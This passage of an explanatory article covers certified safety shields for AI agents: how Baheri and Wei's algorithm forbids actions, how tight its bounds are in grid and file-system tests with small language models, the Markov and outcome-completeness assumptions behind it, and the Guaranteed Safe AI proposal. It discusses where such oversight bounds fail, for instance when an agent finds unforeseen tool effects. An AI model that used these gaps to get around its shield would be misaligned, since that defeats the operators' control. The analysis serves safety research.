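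The algorithm builds the shield by forbidding one action at a time. It prefers removals that lower the bound the most relative to how often a controller pursuing the goal would use the action, and that leave some route to the goal. It always finds a shield that meets the limit, because permitting only HALT gives a bound of zero, but that shield may not be the least restrictive one.

### How tight the agent bound is

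Baheri and Wei first tested their method on a 7 × 7 grid with an unsafe block in the middle. The agent had 16 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one, and its moves slipped 16% of the time. Since they knew the true probabilities, they could compare each bound with the exact worst case. Without a shield, the worst controller was almost certain to enter the block.

With a limit of 10% and logs from 12,000 episodes, the shield's certified bound was 7.2%. Its exact worst-case probability of harm was 0.9%, so the bound was about eight times the exact value. Recomputing the bound for the same shield gave 18.9% with 3,000 episodes and 2.3% with 120,000.

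They then drew 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes, 2,500 and 12,000 episodes, and built a new shield from each. The bound held in all 200 cases. This is consistent with the stated 95% confidence, but it is a weak test because the average bound was 9 times the true worst case for the larger datasets and 38 times for the smaller ones. The true worst case rose from 0.002 to 0.008 with more data, because narrower uncertainty sets let the algorithm forbid fewer actions.

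The shield from the 12,000 episodes still forbade about half of all state-action pairs. A shield built from all the outcomes, including those that the fixed budget discards, would have forbidden about a quarter. For an operator who wants the agent to be useful, the number of forbidden actions may matter more than the looseness of the bound.

In the second environment, a simulated file system, a shield based on best-guess probabilities certified zero risk but failed, because the harmful outcome had never appeared in the logs. The robust shield did not fail. Baheri and Wei also ran a scripted agent and six configurations of small language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, behind one robust shield. None of the 1,050 episodes had an unsafe outcome, which puts the average rate below 0.29% at the 95% confidence level.

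Baheri and Wei designed both environments themselves, so the tests don't show how hard it would be to find suitable facts for real software. The small size of the models matters less for the theorem, which covers any controller behind the shield. But a more capable agent may be more likely to find effects of a tool call that the engineer didn't think of.

### What the guarantees rest on

These methods cover different sets of controllers and require different information in advance.

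| Work | The bound covers | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker | one trained network | exact equations for the environment and the network's weights |
| Huynh and colleagues | every controller using permitted actions | a correct interval MDP |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | every controller that keeps to its budget | a correct robust MDP, or enough samples to learn one |
| Baheri and Wei | every controller behind the shield, for a fixed number of steps | facts that define the states, a list of possible outcomes and logs |

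All four need a model whose states capture everything in the past that affects what happens next. This is a strong assumption for an AI agent, because a handful of yes/no facts must capture everything relevant in a whole transcript. Baheri and Wei calculate how much a violation of this assumption could raise the bound. Suppose that, for the same state and action, the outcome distributions after two different histories differ by a total deviation of at most η. This can move at most η/2 of probability from safe outcomes to harmful ones at each step, so the bound rises by at most T · η / 2 over T steps.

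In the grid test, T was 16 and the certified bound was 0.072. This formula guarantees the limit of 0.10 only if η is at most 0.0035. A dependence of 0.01 could add 8 percentage points.

Baheri and Wei check for hidden history dependence by testing whether the outcomes of an action differ according to the previous state. The grid has no such dependence by construction, and the test correctly found none in any of the 160 state-action pairs with enough data. But the largest measured difference was 0.14, and chance alone could produce differences of up to about 0.17. An η of 0.14 would add 1.12 to the bound and make it useless, so the test is far too insensitive to confirm that η is small enough.

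More data would make the test more sensitive but couldn't confirm the assumption. The test examines only state-action pairs that appear often in the logs, and only the part of the history that someone chose to compare. When Baheri and Wei also compared outcomes by the previous action, the grid data was spread too thinly to test any pair. A clear difference does show that the chosen set of facts is insufficient. The engineer can then add a fact, but needs fresh logs to certify the new model because the old ones influenced its design.

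The list of possible outcomes must also be complete, because leaving one out can invalidate the bound. Robust calculations don't protect against this, since they consider only ways of distributing probability among the listed outcomes. Including outcomes that can't happen only loosens the bound.

A bound that covers different controllers also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whichever controller takes it. A file system meets this requirement when it deletes a file, but a human reviewer might approve requests more readily from a model with a good reputation. Logs from the old model would then be misleading about how the reviewer would respond to the new one.

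Finally, the bound covers only what the definition of harm includes, so if that definition includes deleted files but not leaked ones, the bound doesn't cover leaks. Baheri and Wei's method also assumes that HALT is always safe, which may be false if the agent stops halfway through moving a database. The model then needs a state for the half-finished move, where HALT can't be treated as harmless.

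### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed guarantees of this general kind for much more powerful AI systems. Their approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof or a quantitative bound. In the methods above, the robust MDP is the world model, "the run never reaches an unsafe state" is the specification, and robust value iteration is the verifier.

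The proposal calls for world models that handle both Bayesian uncertainty and Knightian uncertainty, where no single probability distribution is justified. Human behaviour is a central example, since an accurate model of it would be extremely complex and hard to interpret. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person, which may involve chance, and requiring the verifier to check every one. This amounts to imprecise probability. The mathematical work they cite includes that of Vanessa Kosoy, who co-developed infra-Bayesianism.

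One objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that any safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. They also argue that if AI systems can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This last argument seems weaker, because a bound on harm requires a model of every way that harm could occur, not just of the events that a successful plan depends on.

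They also give a simple rule for model errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is about 37%. The possible loss of probability grows with the number of steps, as it does for hidden history dependence, so long tasks need extremely accurate models.

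Harm is also hard to specify. The condition "the agent has made an irreversible call" is easy to check but narrow. Specifying that a chatbot never gives harmful advice would require a detailed model of what people do with the advice and a definition of harm for cases where people disagree.

Alessandro Abate, who co-wrote the proposal, is also a co-author of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' 2026 paper on shields. That paper's first author is supported by a grant from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the British funding body where Dalrymple worked when the proposal appeared. The shields described here have so far been tested on games, grids and small simulations, and their world models are far smaller than a general-purpose AI system would require.
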